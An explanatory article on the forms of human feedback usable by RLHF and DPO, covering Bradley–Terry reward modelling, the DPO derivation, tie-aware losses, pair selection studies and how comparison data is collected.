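# What human feedback RLHF and DPO can use: paired comparisons, numerical ratings and richer formats

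## How human judgements become a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training a language model on people's judgements of what it writes. A language model is a program that continues text. It first learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text, mostly from the web. A model with only this training is a poor assistant. For example, it might continue a question about the capital of France with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy, because a list of such questions is plausible text (Lambert, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

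Developers want to train the model further towards responses that people find good, but for many tasks nobody can write that aim as a formula. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who wants a funny response. It is very hard to set criteria that a program could use to score how funny a response is. A person can still read two attempts and say which is funnier, which is much easier than writing a funny one. RLHF collects many such judgements and converts them into a number that training can increase. Annotators, the people who make these judgements, can record them in several forms, some much harder to convert than others.

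### One judgement, six records

The prompt is the text a person gives the model, and the response is the text the model returns. For example, a model might write two responses to the prompt "How do I boil an egg so that the yolk stays runny?"

Response A: "Lower the egg into boiling water and cook it for six minutes. Then hold it under cold water so that it stops cooking."

Response B: "Soft-boiled eggs make a lovely breakfast! Lower the egg into boiling water and cook it for twelve minutes. Then hold it under cold water so that it stops cooking and is easy to peel."

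Response B is longer and friendlier, and its advice on peeling is useful, but twelve minutes will set the yolk hard. An annotator who knows this can record the same judgement in at least six ways.

| Form | What the annotator does | What the record holds |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Picks the better of the two responses | A is better than B |
| Rating | Scores each response from 1 to 5 | A: 4, B: 2 |
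| Approval label | Gives one response a thumbs-up or thumbs-down | B: thumbs-down |
| Critique | Writes what is right or wrong with a response | "Twelve minutes gives a hard yolk. The rest of B is fine." |
| Corrected response | Rewrites the faulty part | B, with "twelve minutes" changed to "six minutes" |
| Marked sentence | Highlights the faulty part | B, with its second sentence marked as wrong |

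These records hold different amounts of information. The comparison ranks A above B but doesn't show whether A is any good. As Lambert notes of preference data in general, the chosen response only has to beat the alternative shown, and sometimes both are wrong. The ratings do show whether A is good. On the scale he prints, a 4 means correct, clear and useful, and a 2 means partly correct but confusing or incomplete. The approval label applies only to B, and the annotator could have given it without seeing A. Only the critique, the correction or the mark shows that the problem is the cooking time.

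### The three stages of RLHF

Lambert traces the standard recipe to InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI described in 2022. The recipe begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect about 10,000 prompts with good responses and train the model to predict those responses token by token, just as it learned to predict web text. After this training, the model replies to a question instead of continuing the question's text.

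In the second stage, annotators judge responses to a range of prompts (33,000 for InstructGPT), and the developers train a separate model, the reward model, on those judgements. It takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the reward, which is supposed to be high when people would think well of the response. The reward model is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model, with a small extra layer at the end that produces one number for the whole text.

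The third stage is reinforcement learning. The model being trained is now called the policy, a term for any rule that chooses actions. Here the action is a whole response. The policy generates responses to a further set of prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores them, and an algorithm, often proximal policy optimization (PPO), changes the policy so that high-scoring responses become more probable. The cycle then repeats. Raschka, who writes on machine learning, notes in a comparison of RLHF and DPO that the reward model, trained in the second stage, can score responses that no annotator ever compared. Annotators therefore need to judge only a limited number of responses.

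A stand-in can be wrong, so the developers keep a frozen copy of the policy as it was before reinforcement learning, the reference model, and penalise the policy for drifting away from it. The full objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\, r(x,y)\,\big]\;-\;\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\big\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

where $x$ is a prompt from the collection $D$, $y$ a response, $r(x,y)$ the reward, $\pi$ the policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the reference model. The first term is the average reward of the policy's own responses. The second contains the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. It is the average, over the policy's responses, of the logarithm of $\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$. The constant $\beta$ sets the price of drifting.

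Suppose the reward model gives response A a reward of 1.3, $\beta$ is 0.1, and the policy has become twenty times as likely as the reference model to write A. The natural logarithm of 20 is about 3, so the penalty on this response is 0.3 and its net score is 1.0. A larger $\beta$ would keep the policy closer to the reference model, and a smaller one would let it move further away to increase its reward. Some penalty seems necessary, because Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) report in their survey, *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that language models trained without it often learn to produce nonsensical text.

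### From a choice to a number

There is a gap in this account. The annotator who compared the two egg responses recorded a choice, and the objective needs a number for each response. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives every item a hidden strength, and the chance that a judge picks one item over another is the first item's strength divided by the sum of the two. If the strength is $e$ raised to the power of the reward, the chance that an annotator prefers A to B is

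$$P(A \succ B \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)}+e^{r(x,B)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,A)-r(x,B)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The function $\sigma$, the logistic function, turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of one half. Training then looks for the rewards that make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising, over all the comparisons in the data,

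$$\mathcal{L}=-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big)$$

with $y_c$ for the chosen response and $y_r$ for the rejected one.

In the egg example, a reward model early in training might score friendliness too highly and give A a reward of 0.2 and B a reward of 0.7. The difference is −0.5, so the predicted chance of A winning is $\sigma(-0.5)$, or 38%. The annotator chose A, so the loss is −log 0.38, about 0.97. Training lowers the loss by raising A's reward and lowering B's. If they reach 1.3 and −0.7, the difference is 2, the predicted chance is 88%, and the loss is about 0.13. The corrections also shrink as the prediction improves, because the slope of the loss with respect to the difference has a magnitude of one minus the predicted probability. Here it falls from 0.62 to 0.12, so comparisons that the reward model already predicts well hardly change the model.

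The formula uses only the difference between the two rewards, so adding 100 to both leaves the prediction at 88%. Unlike a rating of 4, which means "good" on its own, a reward of 1.3 is meaningful only relative to the reward of another response to the same prompt.

Chaudhari and colleagues set out the assumptions behind all this. RLHF assumes that a function from responses to numbers can represent what a user wants, and that a neural network can approximate this function. It also needs some account of how people's feedback reflects the hidden function. Bradley–Terry is one such account, suited to choices between pairs, and Chaudhari and colleagues urge readers to ask what the alternatives are. Casper and colleagues don't commit to a particular account in their general description of RLHF. The annotator gives some feedback on one or more responses, and the developers fit the reward model with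 a loss suited to that kind of feedback. For ratings, the obvious loss is the squared error between the predicted and actual ratings.

### What RLHF and DPO are said to need

Direct preference optimization (DPO), released in May 2023, trains the policy directly on stored pairs of responses, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Training raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one, using the reference model as the baseline. The reward is then implicit in the policy's own probabilities, and the derivation relies on having two responses to the same prompt.

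This difference has led to a common claim that RLHF can learn from ratings, text and other kinds of feedback, while DPO needs binary choices between paired responses. Metavert's *RLHF vs DPO*, a web page for a general audience, makes part of this claim in a table. Under data requirements, it lists "Pairwise preferences plus scalar reward labels" for RLHF and "Pairwise preferences only" for DPO, although the DPO entry also mentions a variant that works with thumbs-up and thumbs-down.

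The claim is right about the reinforcement-learning stage. Feedback enters the objective only through $r(x,y)$, one number for one response, and the algorithm runs the same way wherever that number comes from. The source could be a reward model trained on comparisons or ratings, a person typing in a number, or, for some tasks, a program that, for instance, checks the result of a calculation. Lambert also describes outcome reward models, which researchers built for mathematics and which learn from single solutions marked correct or incorrect. Developers can also add several numbers together, and Raschka lists combining several sources of reward as one reason to accept the extra machinery of RLHF. The original DPO loss requires two responses, one of them marked as better, so it cannot use a lone rating of 4 out of 5 for response A.

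The numbers in RLHF come mostly from comparisons. In 2023, Casper and colleagues called binary preferences between pairs the most common type of feedback in RLHF, and in 2026 Lambert still describes training on relative judgements as common practice, with ratings often kept as additional information about the data. The usual reason, given in lecture slides from Stanford, is that people's direct ratings are noisy and poorly calibrated, while comparisons can be more reliable. RLHF and DPO therefore very often start from identical records, each containing a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. The documentation of Thinking Machines, an AI company, presents DPO and RLHF as two ways to use the same pairs.

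Even when annotators record more than a choice, the reward model may not be trained on the extra detail. In Anthropic's early work on its Claude models, annotators rated each pair of responses on an eight-point scale from A being far better to B being far better. According to Lambert, the developers then reduced the ratings to "A" or "B" before training, so a pair got the same label whether the annotator thought A was slightly better or far better.

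The reinforcement-learning stage can't use a written critique, such as "Twelve minutes gives a hard yolk", until somebody has built a way to turn it into a number. The stage can use a number from any source, but the conversion is still difficult and has to happen earlier, in the reward model. Some methods train a language model on written feedback without a reward model. Casper and colleagues exclude them from their definition of RLHF for that reason, so it would be a mistake to count them in favour of RLHF.

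Feedback can also be converted for DPO. Two rated responses to the same prompt can form a pair. If A has a 4 and B a 2, A becomes the chosen response, though the pair doesn't record the two-point gap. The pairs in UltraFeedback, a dataset often used with DPO, were made in roughly this way, by matching the highest-rated response to each prompt with a randomly drawn lower-rated one. A correction yields a pair even more directly, since the corrected version of B should beat the original. Some variants of DPO use a different loss. Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) learns from single approval labels, and DPO with an offset requires a minimum gap between the two responses.

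The common claim therefore contrasts one stage of RLHF with the whole of DPO in its original form. This is a fair description of the two methods' equations but a poor description of the data developers use with them.

### Richness against efficiency

The reinforcement-learning stage would take any number, but comparisons became the standard, partly because of what other forms of feedback demand of people. Casper and colleagues argued in 2023 that RLHF faces a trade-off between the richness of feedback and its efficiency. Forms that carry more information per judgement take more effort, are harder to interpret, or both. They classed this as a fundamental limitation, meaning one that better technique within RLHF cannot fully remove.

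Comparisons take little effort to collect, but they can lose important information, as an example in the survey shows. An annotator values every response of type X at 1. The same annotator values responses of type Y at 10 in 40% of cases, but overlooks their merit in the other 60% and values them at 0. Y is therefore worth 4 on average, but X wins 60% of comparisons between the two. A Bradley–Terry reward model that cannot tell the two kinds of case apart will fit this 60% by giving X a reward about 0.4 higher, and reinforcement learning will then favour X. According to the survey, comparisons lead to policies with a high median performance rather than a high average one.

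A rating would have recorded the 10. But annotators are often unsure what number to give a response, and scoring takes more thought than choosing. Scores also vary more between annotators and shift with the order in which the responses appear. A short scale of named grades, such as the 1–5 scale in the egg example, makes the task simpler. The survey warns, citing work from 2022, that the ranking learned from such grades can still be the reverse of the true one when common assumptions fail.

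Sorting responses into categories can be quick, and a thumbs-up or thumbs-down is about the simplest case. But an annotator who finds response B pleasant, well organised and wrong can only choose one or the other, and the developers may read more into that choice than the annotator meant. Corrections give far more information, but they take relatively high effort and depend on the annotator's skill. Someone who has never boiled an egg might suspect that twelve minutes is wrong without knowing that it should be six.

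Free text can convey more in a single judgement than any other format, but it is the hardest to turn into a reward because people write imprecisely and use language differently across cultures. In 2023, Casper and colleagues cited work on inferring rewards from language but wrote that nobody had yet applied those techniques to large language models.

The trade-off is plausible, but the survey supports it with separate studies of each form and does not report how much effort each form takes for the same responses. Its examples of learning from corrections come from robotics, where a correction adjusts a movement rather than text. The argument is also about human effort, but since 2023 developers have come to rely heavily on judge models, which are language models that take the annotator's place. Lambert reports in his 2026 book that most of the popular datasets for DPO and similar methods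 now consist of judgements from such models. Having a judge model write a critique costs little more than having it pick a winner, which weakens the efficiency half of the trade-off, but turning the critique into a reward is still difficult. Lambert still lists single approval labels, feedback on individual tokens and written feedback among the alternatives that researchers have studied in less detail than comparisons.

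## Why DPO needs two responses to the same prompt

DPO starts from the same objective as RLHF. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) rearranges a known solution to that objective so that the policy's own probabilities replace the reward model. This leaves a term that is impractical to compute. The original DPO loss needs two responses to the same prompt because the term cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from the other's.

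### From the RLHF objective to a loss on pairs

For a single prompt $x$, dividing the RLHF objective by $-\beta$ turns the maximum into a minimum. The best policy is then the one that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}-\frac{1}{\beta}r(x,y)\right]$$

Since $r/\beta$ is the logarithm of $e^{r/\beta}$, it can move inside the first logarithm, where it multiplies the reference model's probability. The product is large for responses that the reference model is likely to write and that earn a high reward. Its values don't add up to one across all responses, so it is not yet a probability distribution, but dividing by their sum makes it one:

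$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The quantity to minimise now equals $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)-\log Z(x)$. The term $\log Z(x)$ depends only on the reference model, the reward and $\beta$, so changing the policy doesn't affect it. The divergence is zero when $\pi=\pi^*$ and positive otherwise, so the best policy is $\pi^*$.

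Suppose the reference model could write only the two egg responses, each half of the time. Let $\beta$ be 0.1 and the rewards be 0.2 for A and −0.1 for B. Then $e^{r/\beta}$ is 7.39 for A and 0.37 for B. $Z(x)$ is the average of these, 3.88, and the optimal policy writes A 95% of the time. A real model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about $10^{470}$ possible responses of exactly 100 tokens, and $Z(x)$ is a sum over all of these and the responses of every other length.

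Rafailov and colleagues then solve the same equation for the reward. Taking logarithms gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The first term is the implicit reward. It is easy to compute, because a language model can report the probability of any given response. The second term contains the impossible sum. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and for two responses to the same prompt the second term is the same number:

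$$r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}+\underbrace{\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\log Z(x)}_{0}$$

The DPO loss puts this difference into the reward-model loss, with the policy in training, $\pi$, in place of $\pi^*$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)$$

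At the start of training, the policy is usually a copy of the reference model, so both log-ratios are zero, the predicted chance that A wins is 50%, and the loss is about 0.69. Suppose that after some training the log-ratio is +2 for the chosen response A and −1 for the rejected response B. The policy is now about 7.4 times as likely as the reference model to write A and about 0.37 times as likely to write B. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.1. The gap is 0.3, so the predicted chance that A wins is $\sigma(0.3)$, or about 0.57, and the loss is about 0.55.

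The next update raises the log-probability of A and lowers that of B, with a weight of $\sigma(-0.3)$, or 0.43, multiplied by $\beta$. As in reward-model training, the weight shrinks as the prediction improves. Rafailov and colleagues also tried raising one probability and lowering the other without this weight. In summarisation, the resulting model produced the word "when" over and over.

### What is missing with a single response

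If the annotator judged only response A, there would be no second reward to subtract, and A's reward under the same formula would be $0.2+0.1\log Z(x)$. Suppose the annotator gave A a rating of 4 and the developers tried to fit that rating by squared error. Without $Z(x)$, they could not tell whether training should make A more or less probable. It should make A more probable if $\log Z(x)$ is below 38, because the predicted reward is then below 4, and less probable if $\log Z(x)$ is above 38.

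The two responses also have to share a prompt. If their prompts differ, subtracting one reward from the other leaves $\beta\log Z(x_1)-\beta\log Z(x_2)$, which is generally not zero.

There is a reward scale on which $\log Z(x)$ is always zero. Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding any amount $f(x)$ to the rewards of all responses to a prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the optimal policy. Among reward functions that differ only in this way, exactly one equals the implicit reward, with no $\log Z(x)$ term. But on that scale, the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the reference model's responses to each prompt must be exactly 1. Ratings from 1 to 5 with $\beta$ at 0.1 would give an average of at least $e^{10}$, about 22,000. The ratings for each prompt would need their own correction, and finding it requires computing $Z(x)$.

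The lemma also shows why a single rating is ambiguous. A 4 for response A might mean that A is better than most responses to the egg question, or that the question is easy and nearly every response would get a 4. Only the first is a reason to change the policy. Methods that learn from single responses, such as KTO and direct reward optimisation (DRO), need a baseline other than a second response.

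Nothing in the cancellation limits the number of responses to two, however. If an annotator ranks several responses to one prompt, the Plackett–Luce model, a generalisation of Bradley–Terry, treats the ranking as a series of choices. For the order A, B, C it gives

$$P(A\succ B\succ C)=\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}+e^{r_C}}\cdot\frac{e^{r_B}}{e^{r_B}+e^{r_C}}$$

The unknown term multiplies every exponential here by the same factor, so it cancels within each fraction. Rafailov and colleagues use this cancellation to derive a version of DPO for rankings of any length. DPO can therefore use pairs or longer rankings, but it needs a relative judgement of at least two responses to the same prompt.

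### What a DPO record leaves out

The original DPO loss uses only three pieces of data from each comparison, which are the prompt, the two responses and the label marking which response won. The code that Rafailov and colleagues published computes the loss from that label, $\beta$, and the log-probabilities of the two responses under the policy and the reference model.

Standard DPO does not use the strength of a preference, although some variants, such as DPO with an offset, do. It also has no label for a tie, so developers must either pick a winner or drop the pair.

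The record also cannot show that both responses are bad. The loss depends only on the gap, and log-ratios of −4 and −7 give the same gap as +2 and −1. Training can therefore lower the loss while making both responses less probable. Researchers call this likelihood displacement, and according to *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026), it often occurs with pairs of very similar responses. This can be harmless when both responses are poor, but is a problem when the chosen one is good.

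The loss also leaves out the annotator's reasons. It uses the probability of each response as a whole, so the update acts against B's useful advice on peeling as well as its twelve-minute boiling time.

### IPO and SLiC

Several alternatives to DPO also use pairs and differ from it only in the function they apply to $\Delta$, the difference between the two implicit rewards. DPO applies $-\log\sigma(\Delta)$, identity preference optimization (IPO) uses a squared error, and sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC) uses a hinge, which falls in a straight line and then stays at zero. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) cites work by Tang and colleagues (2024) that derives such losses in a common framework, as different ways of classifying pairs. Without constant factors, the three functions are as follows.

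| Method | Loss for one pair | Value at $\Delta=0.3$ | Where the loss is lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | $-\log\sigma(\Delta)$ | 0.55 | Nowhere: it keeps falling as the gap grows |
| IPO | $(\Delta-\tfrac12)^2$ | 0.04 | At a gap of exactly 0.5 |
| SLiC | $\max(0,\,1-\Delta)$ | 0.70 | At any gap of 1 or more |

The values are not comparable between rows, but the last column matters in practice. If a share $p$ of annotators prefers A to B, the ideal gap for DPO is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. This is 0 when annotators split evenly and about 0.3 when 57% of them choose A. When everybody chooses A, no finite gap is large enough. A dataset with one label per pair makes every pair look unanimous, so DPO can keep widening the gap long after it ranks the two responses correctly. IPO sets a target for the gap and narrows it again if training overshoots, while SLiC stops widening the gap once it reaches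 a set margin.

The original form of SLiC compares the policy's log-probabilities directly, without the reference model's, and adds a separate supervised term to limit drift. It still needs a better and a worse response to the same prompt. Changing the outer function therefore changes how strongly each pair affects training but doesn't remove the need for pairs.

### Admitting ties

Because DPO needs a winner in each pair, developers often discard the pairs closest to a tie. Chen and colleagues quote the developers of Llama 3, who discarded pairs with similar responses, and those of Qwen2, who paired the responses that a reward model scored highest and lowest. Other datasets include ties but label a winner anyway. In *TODO*, Guo, Yin and colleagues (2024) found a pair in a version of UltraFeedback in which two responses about the dancer Ninette de Valois both scored 8.5, but one was marked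 as chosen and the other as rejected. Plain DPO would start with a gap of zero for this pair and then widen it, making one of two equally good responses less probable relative to the other.

Chen and colleagues replaced the Bradley–Terry model with two older models of comparison that give ties a probability of their own. Rao and Kupper reasoned in 1967 that a judge cannot perceive very small differences, so a response must lead by some threshold $\alpha$ before the judge names it the winner. In terms of the gap,

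$$P(A\succ B)=\sigma(\Delta-\alpha),\qquad P(A\sim B)=(e^{2\alpha}-1)\,\sigma(\Delta-\alpha)\,\sigma(-\Delta-\alpha)$$

where $\sim$ denotes a tie. Davidson's model of 1970 instead makes the chance of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two chances of winning, with a constant $\nu$ that sets how common ties are:

$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}+2\nu e^{-\Delta/2}},\qquad P(A\sim B)=2\nu e^{-\Delta/2}\,P(A\succ B)$$

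Chen and colleagues assumed that two equally good responses tie half the time, which means $\alpha=\log 3$ in Rao–Kupper and $\nu=1$ in Davidson. For the earlier gap of 0.3, Rao–Kupper gives A a 31% chance of winning, B a 20% chance, and a tie 49%. Davidson gives 29%, 21% and 50%. When there is no tie, the odds of A beating B are the same in Davidson's model as in Bradley–Terry, while Rao–Kupper shifts them slightly towards the stronger response.

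For a clear preference, the new loss is still minus the logarithm of the winning probability. For a tie, it is minus the logarithm of the tie probability, which is highest when the two implicit rewards are equal, so training pulls them together. Both formulas depend on the rewards only through their difference $\Delta$, so $Z(x)$ still cancels as long as the two responses share a prompt.

Chen and colleagues tested translation from Chinese and French into English with a 7-billion-parameter model, and summaries of Reddit posts with a 2.8-billion-parameter model. For each Chinese sentence, they sampled 32 translations and scored them with BLEURT, an automatic measure of translation quality. They used the best and worst translations as a clear pair and the two different translations with the closest scores as a tied pair, which gave about 16,000 pairs of each kind. For the summaries, they first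 trained a model with DPO and then, for each post, labelled the pair with the smallest implicit reward gap as a tie. They evaluated summaries by how often a reward model scored them above human-written ones.

The table shows the best result of each method, with the divergence from the reference model in brackets. It leaves out one plain DPO run in translation, which scored 67.7 by writing translations about three times too long.

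| Training | Chinese–English, BLEURT | Summaries, win rate |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | 67.1 (29) | 71.5% (57) |
| DPO, clear and tied pairs | 66.6 (18) | 69.5% (71) |
| Rao–Kupper, clear and tied pairs | 67.1 (12) | 68.0% (12) |
| Davidson, clear and tied pairs | 67.1 (13) | 71.5% (54) |

Discarding ties did not lower plain DPO's scores here, but adding tied pairs with a forced winner did. The drawback of discarding ties was how far the model moved from the reference model. In Chinese–English translation, the tie-aware losses reached the same quality with less than half the divergence. For summaries, Rao–Kupper training won 68% of comparisons at a divergence of 12, while plain DPO on clear pairs won about 64% at a divergence of 10. This effect follows from the ideal gap, since a tie trains the policy to keep the ratio of the two responses' probabilities the same as in the reference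 model.

Models trained without ties were also poor at recognising them. One test used a classifier based on Rao–Kupper on held-out Chinese–English pairs, with $\beta$ at 0.1. Using the implicit rewards of a model trained only on clear pairs, the classifier identified 87% of the clear pairs but only 33% of the tied ones. That model usually rated one response in a tied pair as almost certain to win. For a model trained with the Rao–Kupper loss on data that included ties, the figures were about 75% and 72%.

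The benefits are less clear elsewhere. In French–English translation, all the methods scored within a few tenths of a point of each other, and some tie-aware runs produced translations that were much too long. The summarization results rest on 256 comparisons, so differences of two or three points could be chance. Chen and colleagues also used automatic scores to identify ties, because they knew of no substantial dataset in which annotators could declare a tie.

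Guo and colleagues arrived at the same formula as Rao–Kupper and tested it on two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, using 20,000 UltraFeedback pairs, up to 30% of them ties. They report that their method predicted preferences better than DPO, even on data without ties. Neither study separates ties between two good responses from ties between two bad ones, and the losses treat both kinds the same.

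### Which pairs are most useful

If a small difference is a weak signal, one remedy is to choose pairs with a large difference. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* divided UltraFeedback into three parts by the difference between the two scores in each pair. The parts with small differences trained more slowly and produced weaker alignment, so the paper's method starts with large-difference pairs and leaves the difficult ones for later. But pairs with a large difference also tend to have a better chosen response, so this split cannot show whether the difference or the quality of the chosen response matters.

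Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, tried to separate them. Their theory starts from the distributions of chosen and rejected responses, $\pi_c$ and $\pi_r$. If the two responses in a pair are independent draws, the policy that minimises the DPO loss is proportional to

$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_c(y\mid x)}{\pi_r(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

If the distributions of chosen and rejected responses are identical, the ratio between them is 1 everywhere and the policy learns nothing. Pan and colleagues argue that once the distributions differ enough, making the rejected responses even worse adds little, because it mostly changes the ratio for responses that were already rare among the chosen ones.

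The experiments used Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open 8-billion-parameter model that had received supervised fine-tuning but no preference training. A reward model ranked five responses to each prompt. The main measure was AlpacaEval 2, in which a judge model compares responses with those of a fixed competitor and the score is a win rate corrected for length. Before preference training, the model scored 12.7. On UltraFeedback prompts, when the rejected response was always the worst of the five, changing the chosen response from the second-worst to the best raised the score from 25.8 to 36.5. When the chosen response was always the best, changing the rejected response from the worst to the second-best lowered the score only to 33.6.

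Pan and colleagues then built datasets with large and small gaps in quality between the chosen and rejected responses. When the gap was roughly constant, improving the chosen responses added 7.1 to 8.7 points. Wider gaps seemed to add 3.0 to 4.6 points, but the chosen responses in those datasets were also somewhat better. When the researchers kept the chosen responses identical and changed only the rejected ones, a wider gap added just 0.8 to 1.4 points. This is the cleanest comparison in the study, and it supports an earlier proposal in *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) to discard pairs during training if their chosen response is poor.

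Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*. Their largest experiment started from the same Tülu model. The chosen responses came from a 3-billion-parameter model no stronger than the Tülu model, and the rejected ones came from a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The larger model's response always counted as the better one, so no person or judge model compared the responses. DPO on these pairs matched the performance of the fully trained Tülu 3 across 11 benchmarks. The original Tülu 3 recipe had used responses from much larger models and about $10,000 worth of GPT-4o judgements.

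A smaller experiment by Geng and colleagues shows how a model can learn from the difference between two weak examples. Before training, a model with 3 billion parameters wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headings per response. Supervised fine-tuning on responses with three headings reduced the average to 4.4. DPO on pairs in which a response with three headings was preferred to one with two raised it to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. Reversing the preferences lowered the average to 1.1, while training on pairs with equal numbers of headings left it almost unchanged.

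This result is hard to reconcile with Pan and colleagues' theorem that DPO cannot change the probability of a good response that never appears in the sampled pairs. The theorem can't hold exactly for a neural network, because one update changes the probabilities of many responses at once. Their formula for the optimal policy fits the headings result better. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the exponent in the formula is 10, so if a response is only 1.2 times as common among the chosen responses as among the rejected ones, its probability is multiplied by about 6 before rescaling. A small but consistent difference can therefore have a large effect, though the effect in the headings experiment was useless.

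The two studies partly answer different questions. Pan and colleagues mostly measured how well the model did in conversation when it could learn from better responses. Geng and colleagues asked what was possible without better responses, and averaged benchmarks that include mathematics and general knowledge. They also found that the chosen response must not be much worse than what the model already writes, and that above this threshold, the size of the gap between the chosen and rejected responses mattered most. A developer who can obtain excellent responses should probably use them as the chosen ones, but one who can't may still gain from a reliable difference between two ordinary responses. Each study used only a few small models, so it is still unclear how much a wider gap helps in general.

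*Differential Information Distribution* (2025) also gives a theoretical answer to how bad the rejected response should be. It derives the ideal distribution of rejected responses when the chosen ones come from the reference model, which in the notation used here is $\pi_r\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\pi^*)^{\beta}$. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a response that is 100 times as likely under the target policy as under the reference model should be only about 37% rarer among the rejected responses than among the chosen ones, before rescaling. This would favour fairly subtle differences over the widest possible gap. But the calculation requires the target policy $\pi^*$, which the developers are still trying to find.

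A pair's value may also depend on the model trained on it. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) criticises earlier selection methods for judging data quality without considering the model or the training settings. Geng and colleagues' results give some support to this criticism, since the same weak response can be above the threshold for one model and below it for another. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) warns that when models adapt to individual users, training on badly chosen pairs can improve the DPO objective while making the personalised responses worse. A falling loss is therefore not enough to show that the pairs were useful.

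## Collecting comparisons

Developers collect comparisons in much the same way in every project. They choose a prompt, sample two or more responses, show them to an annotator, record the choice, check how often annotators agree and discard the pairs they don't trust. OpenAI described these steps in detail for its InstructGPT data, Anthropic for its helpful-and-harmless data and Meta for its Llama 2 data. These early collections date from 2022 and 2023, and judge models have since taken over much of the work, but most of the problems remain.

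### From a prompt to a stored pair

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) took most of InstructGPT's prompts from customers who were trying earlier versions of the model. They removed near-duplicates and personal details, and accepted at most 200 prompts from each customer. Annotators wrote 6,623 of the 33,207 prompts in the reward model's training data, partly because customers had rarely given instructions to the older GPT-3 models.

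The choice of prompts limits what a model can learn from the data. InstructGPT accepted false premises in questions, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect this is because few of its training prompts contained them. For example, when they asked it why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it suggested several reasons.

Anthropic and Meta had annotators write the prompts themselves. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues asked crowdworkers to hold open-ended conversations with a model and choose between two responses at each turn, so a typical conversation produced about four comparisons. *Llama 2* (2023) explains that Meta asked for simple prompts at first and more complex ones later, and chose comparisons over other formats mainly to collect a wider variety of prompts.

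The two responses have to differ, or the annotator has nothing to choose between. Meta sampled them from two variants of its model and varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random the sampling is. Developers must also decide how unequal the two models should be. *Users as Annotators* (2025) estimates that a response from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model has a 72% chance of beating one from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and a 98% chance of beating one from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters. Learning the winner provides 0.86 bits of information in the first case and only 0.14 in the second, compared with one bit for a fair coin toss. Developers who just want a reliable winner could skip the annotator in the second case. Geng and colleagues did this by always counting the larger model's response as the better one.

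Reading takes up much of the annotator's time. The average response in Meta's data has 234 tokens, so two responses come to about 350 words, or a minute and a half at an ordinary reading speed. Reading all 1,418,091 of Meta's comparisons would therefore take about 35,000 hours, not counting time spent writing prompts or checking facts. Waiting for responses also costs money. At one stage, Anthropic usually generated 16 candidates for a response and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. Crowdworkers pointed out that this slowed the conversations, and Anthropic raised their pay.

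People comparing responses may miss errors even when they read carefully. Bai and colleagues told crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful, but did not expect them to do much fact-checking. The crowdworkers often preferred responses containing web addresses that didn't work.

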